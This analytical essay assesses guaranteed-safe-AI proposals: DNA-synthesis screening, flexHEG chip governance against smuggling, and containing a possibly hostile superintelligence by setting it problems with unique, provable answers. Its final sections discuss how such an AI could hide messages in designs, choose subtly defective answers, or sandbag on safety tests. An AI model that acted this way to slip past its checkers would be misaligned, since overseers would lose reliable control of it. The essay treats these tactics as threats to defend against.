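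The theorem about the machine concerns a small program and requires no biology, and AI agents can already write proofs about small programs cheaply. The hardware is harder to secure. DARPA did not allow physical attacks when its red team tried to break into the verified quadcopter, but the owner of a benchtop synthesiser can take it apart at leisure. Omohundro wants sensors that detect tampering and delete the machine's cryptographic keys. The signature method must also remain secure for as long as the machine is in use. This isn't guaranteed, since AI agents found easier ways to forge signatures for old 1024-bit RSA keys.

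This reply is the most restrictive of the three. The machine refuses every sequence that nobody has approved yet, including most sequences used in original research. If a laboratory wanted to test 500 new variants of an enzyme each week, and each took ten minutes to review, the reviews would take 83 hours a week, or about two full-time reviewers. The governing body could save time by approving whole families, such as every variant of the enzyme with up to five changes. But it would then have to know that no member of the family is dangerous, which is the biological question the signatures were supposed to avoid.

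With a list, the machine will also build any dangerous sequence the committee signs by mistake, and the theorem will still be true.

### A factory that makes only protective equipment

By 2026 Dalrymple was proposing a defence that doesn't require judging whether a DNA sequence is dangerous. In *Alignment with Awakening*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he says that biological attacks are harder to defend against than cyberattacks, but that defence is still possible because a pathogen can't infect people if its particles never reach the air they breathe. He imagines a factory run by a superintelligence that produces protective equipment, or more such factories, all over the world. He also mentions keeping the air pressure inside buildings higher than outside, so that contaminated air doesn't leak in. People would verify only that the factory's robots make this equipment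 and not, for example, drones.

This specification blocks no biological research, because it only forbids the factory from making anything other than masks. Its world model has to describe machine tools and materials, which engineers understand far better than biologists understand RNA. Engineers can also choose machines that can do little besides make masks. A production line that can only cut, press and weld filter fabric should need a much shorter proof than a hall full of general-purpose robot arms, which could make almost anything. If the factory has to build other factories, it will need more general machines and therefore a harder proof. Designing the mask is a separate problem, because a superintelligent designer could exploit vague instructions.

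| Proposal | Who or what judges the biology | Harmless work it forbids |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that a sequence is harmless | A model linking molecules to disease | Unknown until somebody can write the model |
| Cell-entry test | A model of protein interactions | Some gene therapies and drugs, fewer if antibodies are available |
| List of approved sequences | Committees | Every new sequence until a committee signs it |
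| Protective-equipment factory | Nobody | No biological research, only the factory's other products |

The specifications get easier to write further down the table because they are less about living things and more about a machine. The specification claim is therefore right about the task that Dalrymple and colleagues set in 2024, but wrong about the last two tasks in the table. A proposal that is easier to specify doesn't always forbid less harmless work. The list is much easier to specify than the cell-entry test, but it blocks more research because it treats everything unfamiliar as dangerous.

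The list and the harmlessness proof are meant to keep people from making a pathogen, while masks only help protect people from one that has been made. Masks also work only if people have them, wear them properly and know when to put them on. They do little against a disease that doesn't spread through the air.

### Screening in 2025 and 2026

Today's screening involves no proofs. Usually, a supplier's software compares each order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, the supplier investigates the customer, the institution and the intended use, as Gammack explains in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. Gammack, who works for one of these suppliers, says many of them follow a common protocol, but nobody requires them to.

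The American screening rules have been unsettled for most of the last two years. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026), the government first issued voluntary guidance in 2010 and later made screening a condition of federal research funding. An executive order in May 2025 told agencies to revise or replace the latest version, a 2024 framework (ASPR, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*), but the replacement was 15 months late.

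During the delay, suppliers approached a deadline to switch from screening DNA by resemblance to screening it by function, which the critics say nobody can specify. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) explains that from 13 October 2026, suppliers would have to catch sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they resemble nothing on a government list. Eleven days before the deadline, the government still hadn't issued the guidance it had promised on how to do this, perhaps partly because of the pending replacement.

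NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the main terms of the new policy, released on 5 November 2026. Recipients of federal life-sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers, who screen orders, verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for determining them. It will also test the screening programs and suppliers with simulated attacks. Violators can lose their funding at once and remain ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

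Its rule for benchtop machines is close to Omohundro's idea. A machine must refuse any job that a verified screening program hasn't authorised, apart from limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked. But NIST verifies the program by testing it, without a mathematical proof. A screening program also lets an unfamiliar sequence through if it finds no signs of danger, whereas Omohundro's machine would refuse the sequence until somebody had signed it.

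That difference matters more as AI gets better at designing sequences unlike anything in nature. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* describes an October 2025 study in *Science* in which some AI-redesigned proteins evaded suppliers' screening software in computer tests. The researchers did not show that the designs would be dangerous, and screening companies released fixes before the study appeared. The article also reports that in August 2026, *Science* published a study in which a team used AI to design the genomes of 16 working viruses that infect bacteria.

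The quick repair reflects well on the companies involved, but it is weak evidence about future designs because, like a software patch, it fixes only the flaws that somebody found. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, write that AI agents' current abilities may make many screening methods inadequate without further updates, and that today's screening is not sufficient by itself. They work at Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that has long promoted screening, so the admission carries some weight. One of their goals for 2030 is for 90% of suppliers to correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic tests, which would still leave one supplier in ten failing.

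### What one missing supplier costs

Another of Sentinel Bio's goals for 2030 is that more than 80% of companies selling synthetic DNA or benchtop machines screen both orders and customers. If exactly 80% did, an attacker who picked a company at random would have a four in five chance of facing a check, but one who knew which companies don't screen would face none. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want policies and disclosures to leave attackers unsure which suppliers might let an order through. This secrecy may deter an amateur, but it is much weaker protection against a capable AI that can collect information patiently.

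A water company that adopts verified software gets the full benefit whatever other companies do. But a DNA supplier that refuses a dangerous order can't protect even its own staff if a careless competitor fills it, because a pathogen made anywhere can infect people everywhere. Gammack similarly writes that one provider's failure can undermine the work of all the others. The careless supplier also has a commercial advantage, since screening costs money, delays orders and sometimes means turning a customer away.

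The American policy leaves several such gaps. It doesn't cover private laboratories, companies or individuals who take no federal money, and a supplier that serves only those customers has little reason to pay for screening. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports the reactions of three American specialists. Drew Endy of Stanford calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubts whether NIST will get the money to enforce it. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that the policy applies only in the United States and only to new machines. Manufacturers may offer to buy back or exchange old ones but don't have to. Kevin Esvelt of MIT hopes that suppliers will nevertheless start screening all their customers, which would make it harder for a skilled person acting alone to get synthetic DNA.

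Congress could close the domestic gap. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* describes a January 2026 bill that would direct the Commerce Department to make gene synthesis providers screen their orders and customers, regardless of who is paying. NTI reports that major American synthesis companies have endorsed legislation covering the whole domestic market. Other countries are harder to reach. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand have their own initiatives, and Hopkins (2026) suggests in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep access to American customers. That is plausible for large exporters, but suppliers without American customers would not have this incentive.

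Of the methods that people could build soon, the approved list would be the strongest against a capable adversary. Redesigning a dangerous sequence wouldn't get it past the list, because the new sequence would have no signature. But the list protects only if practically every supplier and machine in the world follows the rule, including machines that laboratories bought years ago. The cell-entry test has the same weakness, and it also needs biological knowledge that nobody has yet. Ordinary screening is worth having against careless or less skilled attackers, and a flagged order can alert the police, but screening can't guarantee protection against an AI that designs sequences to look harmless.

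Protective equipment depends least on other people's cooperation. A country that stockpiles good masks protects its population from an airborne pathogen even if suppliers abroad don't screen their orders. Gronvall calls screening necessary but only one tool among many. She also wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, because they would help in natural pandemics too.

A universal rule for synthesis machines would remove one way for a dangerous AI to do enormous harm, though none of these measures would stop anyone from training such an AI. The AI that helps to build the defences need not be very capable, since checking a signature takes no intelligence. It is difficult to get every country and every machine owner to accept the list, and a mathematical proof can help only by letting them check that the others have complied.

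## Computer chips with provable limits on AI training

A rule for AI chips might keep people from building a dangerous AI in the first place, whereas a rule for DNA synthesisers would close one route by which it could do harm. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips that few companies can make. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) explains that this makes computing power attractive to regulators because they can detect it, deny people access to it and measure it. Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is burning all GPUs. Several advocates of guaranteed safe AI would instead design GPUs so that they can't carry out a forbidden training run. If they succeeded, the prevention claim would be false for at least one bounded use.

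### Hardware that runs only proved code

In the 1990s the computer scientist George Necula proposed proof-carrying code. A program comes with a proof that it will obey a stated rule, and the computer checks the proof before running the program. Tegmark and Omohundro extend the idea to physical devices they call provably compliant hardware. GPUs of this kind would run only programs with a valid proof. If every powerful chip worked this way, someone who downloaded an open model and wanted to misuse it would have no powerful chip to run it on. The checks would take little computing time, because the operating system could keep a record of the proofs it had already checked.

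The rule is again hard to write. Tegmark and Omohundro's requirements include "never invents bioweapons", which nobody can yet state formally. They also expect that the proved programs will generally not be neural networks, because the inner workings of networks seem too messy to verify. They hope that AI will translate what a network has learned into ordinary code. But today's leading models are neural networks, so a GPU that enforced the strict version now would run none of them.

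Their simpler suggestions need no proof about the AI. A chip could use a clock to stop running a program after an expiry date, or a satellite positioning receiver to work only inside certain borders. It could also depend on a "crypto drip", a steady supply of digital tokens from a regulator. If each token lasted an hour, the regulator could shut down every dependent AI within an hour by issuing no more. The specification is one line long, like the rule that a DNA machine builds only signed sequences. But anyone who stole the regulator's key could keep a rogue AI running, and anyone who blocked the tokens could switch off a hospital's AI.

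### The parts of a flexHEG

The most detailed design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, which Dalrymple conceived. The memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024) gives the reason for it: governments can impose safety rules effectively only if they are sure that no serious attempt to flout them would succeed. ARIA then commissioned three reports. In the main one, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), whose co-authors include Ammann and Dalrymple, the design has these parts:

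- A guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world. It can read all the data and instructions that pass in either direction, encrypt what leaves the chip, and sign statements about what the chip has done. Its design is public, so that anyone can examine it.
- A sealed enclosure holds the AI chip, its memory and the guarantee processor. If sensors detect tampering, a separate mechanism erases the secret keys. It can also blow microscopic fuses that disable the AI chip for good. Nobody can trigger this remotely, because the mechanism is independent of the guarantee processor.
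- An optional set of rules tells the guarantee processor which work to block. Without it, the device only helps its owner prove things to other people. The owner alone could control the rules, or a group of states could have to sign every change.
- Regular updates, perhaps every three months, keep the software current. A device that misses one stops working.

The updates let the rules change as AI does, but they also give power to whoever signs them. A group of states could shut down a member's data centres by withholding a signature. *flexHEG* (Dalrymple, 2025) calls for a device that never spies on its owner and remains available for use, but compulsory updates make availability hard to guarantee. Petrie and colleagues admit that a worldwide system for controlling computing power could be abused. They suggest requiring several rival states to approve each rule, or using the devices only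 for verification.

### What a count of operations can prove

Suppose a treaty limits the training of each model to 10^25 arithmetic operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than that poses systemic risk. A laboratory has 10,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, which is realistic for Nvidia's H100. Together they would reach the limit in 29 days. Each chip's guarantee processor counts the chip's operations and signs the total. The processors then combine their totals into one signed statement that training the model took fewer than 10^25 operations, without revealing the exact number or anything about the model's design.

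This works only if the count follows the model. Otherwise the laboratory could train for 28 days, move the model to another cluster and start again from zero. So the chips must export the model with its count, and encrypt the model so that only other flexHEG devices can read it. These rules are about numbers, keys and messages, so people can specify them exactly. The program that enforces them could be small enough to verify with the methods that already work for kernels. Counting also requires no intelligence, so the power claim doesn't apply.

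Petrie and colleagues say the devices could also show that a particular set of chips has never been used to train a model above the limit. IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* adds that developers could prove, without exposing sensitive information, that a model had passed certain safety tests.

Counting the operations used in a training run cannot prove that a permitted run is safe. Computation is only a rough measure of a model's ability, and it becomes less reliable as training methods improve. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, then after five years 10^25 operations could train a model that would have needed 3.2 × 10^26 at the start. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would also forbid more harmless research.

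Safety tests don't close this gap, because a developer can train a model to do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. Petrie and colleagues call making tests robust against this a very difficult open problem. The device also can't determine what people will do with a result. An AI searching a program for flaws does the same computation whether its user wants to repair them or exploit them. The specification claim is therefore correct for the rule "train only safe models", but not for "train nothing larger than this".

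### Whether the proof describes the machine

A foreign laboratory might show an inspector a correct proof about the guarantee processor's software, but the machine might run different software, or its counter might not be connected to anything. Dickson asks how anyone can know that such a proof describes the actual machine. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* lists this as the objection that proofs lack "portability".

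In the FlexHEG design, each device proves its identity with its own secret key for digital signatures. The inspector sends the device a random number, and the device signs this number together with its count and a fingerprint of the software it is running. The random number prevents the laboratory from replaying an old answer, and the fingerprint shows whether the software is the version the proof covers. Since opening the enclosure should erase the key, a valid signature is also evidence that nobody has opened it.

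That last step depends on physical engineering. Tegmark and Omohundro want a proof that a device would detect every physically possible attack, but they list this as an unsolved problem. Someone could also alter the chip before it reaches the enclosure. Tegmark and Omohundro mention an attack that hides a capacitor in a chip. A rare instruction gradually charges the capacitor until it opens a back door. A flexHEG with such a flaw would sign everything correctly until somebody used the back door.

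Petrie and colleagues propose that rival states monitor the factories and take apart a random sample of finished devices. If 1% of a batch had altered chips, a sample of 300 would miss them all about 5% of the time (0.99^300). If only 0.1% were altered, the inspectors would miss them 74% of the time. But in a batch of 100,000, that is 100 chips, which would need eight years to perform 10^25 operations. A limit on large training runs can therefore still work if a few altered chips get through, whereas one careless DNA supplier may be enough to cause a disaster. Ansari likewise argues that the hardware should show signs of tampering, as in nuclear inspections, but need not be impossible to break into.

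*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a way to avoid the problem without modifying the chips. Taps on every cable into and out of a data centre would record a fingerprint of all the data passing through. An auditor could later demand the original data behind any fingerprint and have a secure facility check it. A gateway device would remove hidden channels, such as messages in the timing of signals. The design contains no processor that both sides have to trust, and it should work with chips already in use. It wouldn't stop a forbidden run, but it is meant to make secretly extracting the results infeasible. The researchers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

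### How close the hardware is

Ansari rates counters built into the chip as technically plausible but without a working prototype. Governments need these counters for a treaty more than any of the other ideas the paper assesses, yet they are among the least mature of the 20. The H100 already counts its operations, but engineers designed those counters for debugging, and the chip's owner can access them through its firmware. One proposal would spread 10,000 security circuits across the chip. Each would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would use at most 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. Space is therefore not an obstacle, but the circuits would have no enclosure to protect them. Nobody has yet published how much flexHEG would slow a chip down by passing all its data through a guarantee processor.

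Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years and wide deployment another four years. If the work had started in April 2026, when Ansari's paper came out, it would finish between late 2031 and 2034. AI could shorten the design work, but new chips would still have to replace old ones. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that some readers will think the plan is too slow to be useful.

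*AIBoMGen* (January 2026) describes a software platform, feasible sooner than flexHEG, that produces signed records of how a model was trained. Because users who could run their own code could falsify the records, the platform accepts only a few approved types of training, all much simpler than that of a modern language model. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends working on simpler hardware limits, such as chips that need a licence to operate, in parallel with flexHEG.

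### Rivals who want proof from each other

Ammann argues that guarantees anyone can audit help people cooperate even when they don't trust each other. Two states might both prefer a joint limit over a race, but each fears that the other is cheating. Ordinary inspections could check for cheating, but they could also teach a rival how to build better models. A neutral inspector would need the trust of every major power. Petrie and colleagues think such a body would be extremely hard to find or create, and they intend their devices to do its job.

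A small calculation shows how much the assurance matters. Suppose keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each state, and losing a race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. A state that cheats has a 75% chance of winning, and any race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. Cheating then has a 0.9 × 0.75 = 67.5% chance of bringing a win without a catastrophe, so a state gains by cheating only if winning is worth more than about 1.5 times as much as the agreement. Petrie and colleagues get the same threshold in their own model.

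Now suppose winning is worth 1.4. Neither state would cheat if it trusted the other, but one might suspect that its rival is racing in secret. If it is right, it has a 25% chance of winning if it keeps its promise and a 50% chance if it races too. Once it puts the chance that its rival is cheating above about 15%, it does better by breaking the agreement, even though both states would have preferred to keep it. A signed count that the suspicious state can check for itself could keep its estimate below that level.

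The states would also need to detect cheating quickly. If cheaters could hide long enough to win 95% of the time, cheating would be worthwhile once winning was worth 1.17 times as much as the agreement. The laboratory with 10,000 chips would reach the limit in 29 days, so a check every three months could miss the whole training run. The states would have to check counts much more often, or give the devices a rule that stops training at the limit.

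The argument also depends on leaders seeing the danger. Leaders who think a race carries no risk of catastrophe have less reason to keep the agreement, and no device can change that. The count must also cover every large cluster the rival has, because a state could report honestly on its sealed chips and train a dangerous model on other chips.

### Chips outside the agreement

Data centres already contain many chips without guarantee processors. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers ways to retrofit existing hardware or change only its firmware or software. Owners could also add seals and cameras. These measures are weaker, and an owner who wants to cheat won't volunteer for them. Petrie and colleagues accept that some groups will always have computing power outside any scheme, and expect flexHEG to govern only the largest training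 runs.

Smuggling shows how hard even that may be. American law restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and in 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting them. On 3 December 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export rules.

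AP's *Jensen Huang concedes that Nvidia chips have been smuggled* reports Huang's explanation that the leak is somewhere among "our customers' customers' customer". Computers often stay in their boxes for weeks or months before anyone sets them up. When Nvidia tried to inspect shipments to Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, it got the impression that Megaspeed didn't want all the boxes looked at, and stopped selling to the company. Huang said Nvidia had found no evidence that Megaspeed smuggled chips but was still investigating.

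Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites a *Financial Times* investigation that found $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. It also quotes the researcher Erich Grunewald as saying that some shipments contain 10,000 GPUs. That many H100s could perform 10^25 operations in about a month, so failing to detect one such shipment could mean missing a whole training run above the treaty's limit.

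Grunewald also explains how a chip could help prove its location. A server at a known place sends it a signal, and the chip replies with its cryptographic identity. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that whatever sent it is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, could not answer a server there in less than 17 milliseconds. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is far away, since the network may be congested. The distance limit is sound, but it applies to the secret key behind that identity. A smuggler who extracted the key could leave it in Malaysia and take the chip to China, so the chip has to resist tampering.

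The chip may also stay where it should be while someone uses it remotely. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the committee, cited reports of Chinese developers using advanced chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. A location check would not flag those chips, but a count of operations would register the training wherever the customer was. This is one reason flexHEG could achieve more than location tracking.

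### The law in December 2026

Congress is close to requiring some of this technology. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that on the day of the hearing Scott gave the last approval needed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill. The defence bill had not yet passed, although Congress has passed one every year for half a century. The three bills would do different things:

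| Bill | What it would do | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad | What the chips compute |
| AI Overwatch Act | Block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote access by Chinese AI firms | Training by anyone else |
| Match Act | Press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking machines to China, and eventually impose controls on them | Machines that China already has or builds itself |

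None of the three bills limits how large a model anyone may train. An American company could comply with all of them and still train a dangerous AI in the United States. The Chip Security Act would let chipmakers monitor their inventory instead of putting anything in the chip. The bills are meant to preserve an American lead over China, but the critics think a dangerous AI would be equally deadly whichever country built it.

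They could still help flexHEG indirectly. Petrie and colleagues expected demand for security and export controls to produce most of the components first, with treaties following later. The industry had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 30 November Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI computing power) outside the United States to use its tracking tool. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs and that Nvidia also plans physical inspections but has disclosed no penalties for customers who fail to comply. The announcement came a day before Huang faced House lawmakers, so political pressure may have prompted the move more than any technical advance did.

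Another bill would pay people to report chip smuggling. According to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, whistleblowers could receive 10% to 30% of the fines resulting from their information. The bill needs no new hardware, and an employee who saw 10,000 GPUs leave a warehouse could report them even if no tool was tracking them.

### China's own chips

A country that makes its own advanced chips can leave guarantee processors out of them. Petrie and colleagues accept that even a treaty enforced by hardware couldn't bind such a state permanently. The state could start making ordinary chips again and gradually leave the agreement.

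China is trying to make such chips. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that supporters of the Match Act hope to slow this effort by restricting Chinese access to tools from the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. The delay would be useful if governments used it to build a verification system. Ansari warns that chip manufacturing won't stay this concentrated for long, and that developing and deploying the hardware would take about all the time left.

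The bills also make a joint system less likely in one respect. American chips with guarantee processors can limit Chinese training runs only if Chinese laboratories use those chips. A sales ban gives the laboratories more reason to rely on Chinese chips, which the United States does not control. Under a treaty, China would have to put guarantee processors in its own chips and let foreigners monitor its factories, and the United States would have to accept the same. The United States may find such a treaty harder to negotiate if it has just cut off China's chip supply.

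### How much the technology contributes

Limiting the size of a training run takes only modest technology. The specification is short, counting operations doesn't require powerful AI, and a limit of 10^25 operations would not affect the many uses of AI that need far less training. If nearly every large cluster had such a limit, nobody could train a model above it without breaking into sealed hardware, building secret factories or collecting thousands of older chips. That would be a large strategic effect, and the critics' claim about prevention would be wrong, at least until better methods made smaller runs dangerous.

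Most of that effect would have to come from law and treaty. A signed count covers only the chips that signed it, so confidence that no other large cluster exists would have to come from chip registries, factory inspections and intelligence work. Governments would also have to choose the limit, lower it over time and respond to violations. Petrie and colleagues concede that simpler checks could make flexHEG unnecessary if the main states trusted each other enough.

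The hardware matters most to governments that have little trust in their rivals but would accept a limit if they could check on others without revealing their own secrets. For them, a reliable count could decide whether an agreement survives. It offers nothing to governments that would never sign and little to those that already trust their rivals. Whether the United States and China would accept a limit on these terms is a political question, and Dalrymple himself has since lost faith in international agreement. In December 2026 neither a treaty nor a working flexHEG existed, and Congress was still deciding whether chipmakers must know which country their chips are in.

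## Scientific and engineering problems with one provably best answer

Designing a better filter or supply chain may take a great deal of intelligence, whereas counting a chip's operations takes none. The best designer may one day be an AI far more capable than the people who use it. Dalrymple and Ammann think people could get useful work from an AI that capable, even a hostile one, if they gave it only problems with a single best answer. In a July 2026 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Dalrymple compares unsafe AI to uranium, which can do valuable work inside a well-engineered vessel.

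### An answer the AI can't choose

Suppose people ask an AI for the prime factors of 8,051, listed from smallest to largest, and it returns 83 and 97. Anyone can multiply the two numbers and confirm that both are prime, and mathematicians have proved that no other primes have the same product. A checker that runs these tests will therefore reject any other answer, regardless of the AI's goals.

For an engineering problem, the AI would have to prove both that its design meets the specification under the world model and that no other design does. As Ammann explains in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, the AI then controls at most one bit, because it can only give the right answer or decline.

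The theorem-proving oracle had the same limit, but it could output only yes or no, whereas here a whole design comes out of the box. Even in a file of a million characters, the AI chooses only one bit if nothing in the file could have been different. To maintain that limit, people must keep the proofs in the box after the checker has read them, because the AI could write them in many ways. People must also use a file format that allows only one way to write down each design, and release the answer at a fixed time, as in Alice's design for the oracle.

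Where uniqueness is too hard to prove, Ammann would let several answers pass, as long as the choice among them carries little information. If 1,000 answers pass, the choice carries about 10 bits, far too few for a computer program or a persuasive letter. But the choice may still let the AI do harm. Suppose one acceptable design in a thousand has a hidden defect that the AI would like people to build. If 1,000 designs pass and the defects are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one has the defect, and the AI can pick that one. The chance falls to 1% if ten pass, and to 0.1% if only one passes, however capable the AI is.

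### Fifty tie-breakers for a mask

Dalrymple's example is a protective mask with a given cost, weight and filtering efficiency. Suppose it must cost at most £1, weigh at most 15 grams and stop at least 95% of fine particles. A vast number of designs would meet these requirements, and Dalrymple mentions the danger that an AI could engrave messages in the design. If the AI could set each of 200 small dimensions to any of ten values without breaking a requirement, its choice would carry about 664 bits, enough for an 83-character message.

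His remedy is a ranked list of about fifty further criteria, many of which nobody really cares about, such as the smoothest shape or the most uniform curvature. Each criterion applies only to designs that tie on every criterion above it, and the list continues until one design is left.

The order of the list matters a great deal, as three invented designs show:

| Design | Particles stopped | Resistance to breathing | Cost |
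|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99.0% | 240 pascals | £0.90 |
| B | 98.9% | 90 pascals | £0.40 |
| C | 95.0% | 60 pascals | £0.10 |

Most people would probably choose B. But if filtering comes first, A beats B by a tenth of a percentage point, although it is nearly three times as hard to breathe through. If cost or breathing resistance comes first, C wins, although it has the lowest filtering allowed. Measured quantities rarely tie exactly, so the first criterion nearly always decides the winner. B wins if filtering comes first but is rounded to the nearest whole per cent, so that A and B tie, and breathing resistance comes second. Someone therefore has to decide how coarsely to round each criterion as well as what order to put them in.

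Forgetting a tie-breaker does little harm. If the list omits the direction of the weave, for example, and 180 designs differ only in that, the AI can't prove that any of them is the unique best answer. So none of them leaves the box, and people have a reason to look for the missing tie-breaker.

A missing requirement gives no such warning. Suppose nobody specified how well the mask must fit. One mask stops 99% of the particles that pass through its fabric, but 10% of the air leaks in around the edges, so about 11% of the particles get through. Another stops only 95% but leaks 1% of the air, so about 6% get through. The second mask protects nearly twice as well, yet the specification ranks the first higher. Both of the AI's proofs would be valid. Uniqueness removes the AI's freedom to choose a bad mask, but it doesn't help if people have specified a bad mask as the best one.

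### Proving that nothing better exists

Proving that a design is uniquely best can be much harder than proving that it works. If a mask involves fifty yes-or-no choices, there are more than 10^15 possible masks. Checking one of them may be quick, but proving it is the best means ruling out all the others. Sometimes there is a mathematical shortcut. For example, if the quantity being minimized is a bowl-shaped function of the dimensions, it has only one lowest point. Many design problems don't have this shape, and the shortest proof may be too long for anyone to write. The AI would then have to decline even if it was doing its best.

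Engineers can make the proof easier by considering only a simple family of designs, but the best mask may be outside that family. Even without that restriction, the specification rules out every good answer except one.

The AI also needs a world model to state its proofs in. Dalrymple thinks people could write one because scientific theories tend to be short, even though the best engineering designs, and the proofs that they work, may be too complicated for anyone to follow. He imagines thousands or hundreds of thousands of scientists auditing the theories with help from AI, while a program checks the proofs.

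The model would only have to support proofs of statements such as "the probability of three hurricanes at once is less than 1%". Some calculations could come from a neural network that nobody understands. For example, the equations for air flow are hard to solve, but anyone can put a proposed solution into them and measure how far it is from satisfying them. A further argument then has to use that measurement to limit the error in the predicted flow.

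### A share of the economy

Dalrymple guesses that the valuable work left under such limits, tasks for which people could specify a unique solution, generates about 5% to 12% of GDP. In an economy of £3 trillion a year, roughly the size of Britain's, that would be £150 billion to £360 billion. He gives no calculation for this estimate, which assumes that people have enough time to write all the specifications. He adds that it is far less than unrestricted AI could produce.

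Even if the estimate is right, it is little guide to protection, because GDP measures what people pay for. Better delivery schedules could be worth billions without protecting anyone. The market for masks is small until a pandemic starts, and free software such as OpenSSL barely shows up in GDP although much of the internet depends on it for security.

### Outputs stronger than their checkers

Yudkowsky argues in point 30 of his list that no output people can check would be enough to save the world. If people can't already carry out a pivotal act, he says, the plan for it must rely on things the AI has worked out and they don't know, so they can't foresee all the plan's results. He adds that if they could fully foresee the results of an AI's plans, the AI would have to be much weaker than they are in that field.

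This underrates how much people can check without understanding it. The maintainers of Lean and Mathlib certified the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis without having to understand its argument, and no mathematician had found a proof unaided. Dalrymple hopes for the same in engineering. Where a formal model covers the effects people care about, an AI can be much stronger than they are and still produce outputs they can check.

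Yudkowsky's argument is stronger for effects that the model leaves out. Elsewhere in the list he imagines showing the design of an air conditioner to people in the thirteenth century. Even with correct drawings, they wouldn't know why the air comes out cold, because the machine uses physical laws they haven't discovered. A superintelligence's mask might likewise do something that no current theory predicts. Uniqueness reduces this danger considerably. If only one design passes, the AI can't have picked it for a secret effect, so any such effect would be an accident, as with other new products. The AI could still make harm more likely by answering only when the one acceptable design is harmful.

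His conclusion about pivotal acts still holds, because nobody in the dispute has named a problem with a unique answer that would stop other people from building dangerous AI. The nearest candidate may be a better sealed enclosure for AI chips. An AI could help design one, but the enclosure would be of little use until governments agreed to install it.

### Protective work inside and outside the share

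Some smaller protective tasks do have one provably best answer. The owner of a program could ask for the shortest message that makes the program read outside its own memory and, if several are equally short, the first in alphabetical order. At most one message qualifies, and the owner can use it to find and repair the flaw, though an attacker could use it too. The cheapest way to run a power grid within proved limits would also qualify, given enough tie-breakers. A vaccine is harder because nobody has a model of the immune system good enough to prove that one design is best. People could still ask for the molecule that best fits a given shape, and then test it in the usual way.

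Developing new theories of alignment is not in this class of problems. Asking for the best theory requires a criterion for comparing theories, and alignment researchers don't agree on one. Adding tie-breakers doesn't help without that first criterion. The AI could prove or refute a precise conjecture, but most of the work is finding the right conjecture, as Arbital's Bob complained. Persuading governments and negotiating treaties are also not in this class, because they depend on how particular people will react.

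The specification claim is therefore wrong about a fair amount of engineering and right about the research that would do most to make powerful AI trustworthy. Dalrymple's scheme could help people survive longer alongside dangerous AI, but gives them little direct help in working out how to build safe AI.

### Whether containment is the easy part

All of this assumes that the AI has no other way out. Dalrymple calls containment "the easy part". He thinks people could build a container that would hold a superintelligence for at least 20 or 30 years, after which it might exploit unknown physics. Companies can't yet reach the highest level on a security scale from RAND, an American research institute, but he expects them to do so within a few years because they want to keep competitors' spies out.

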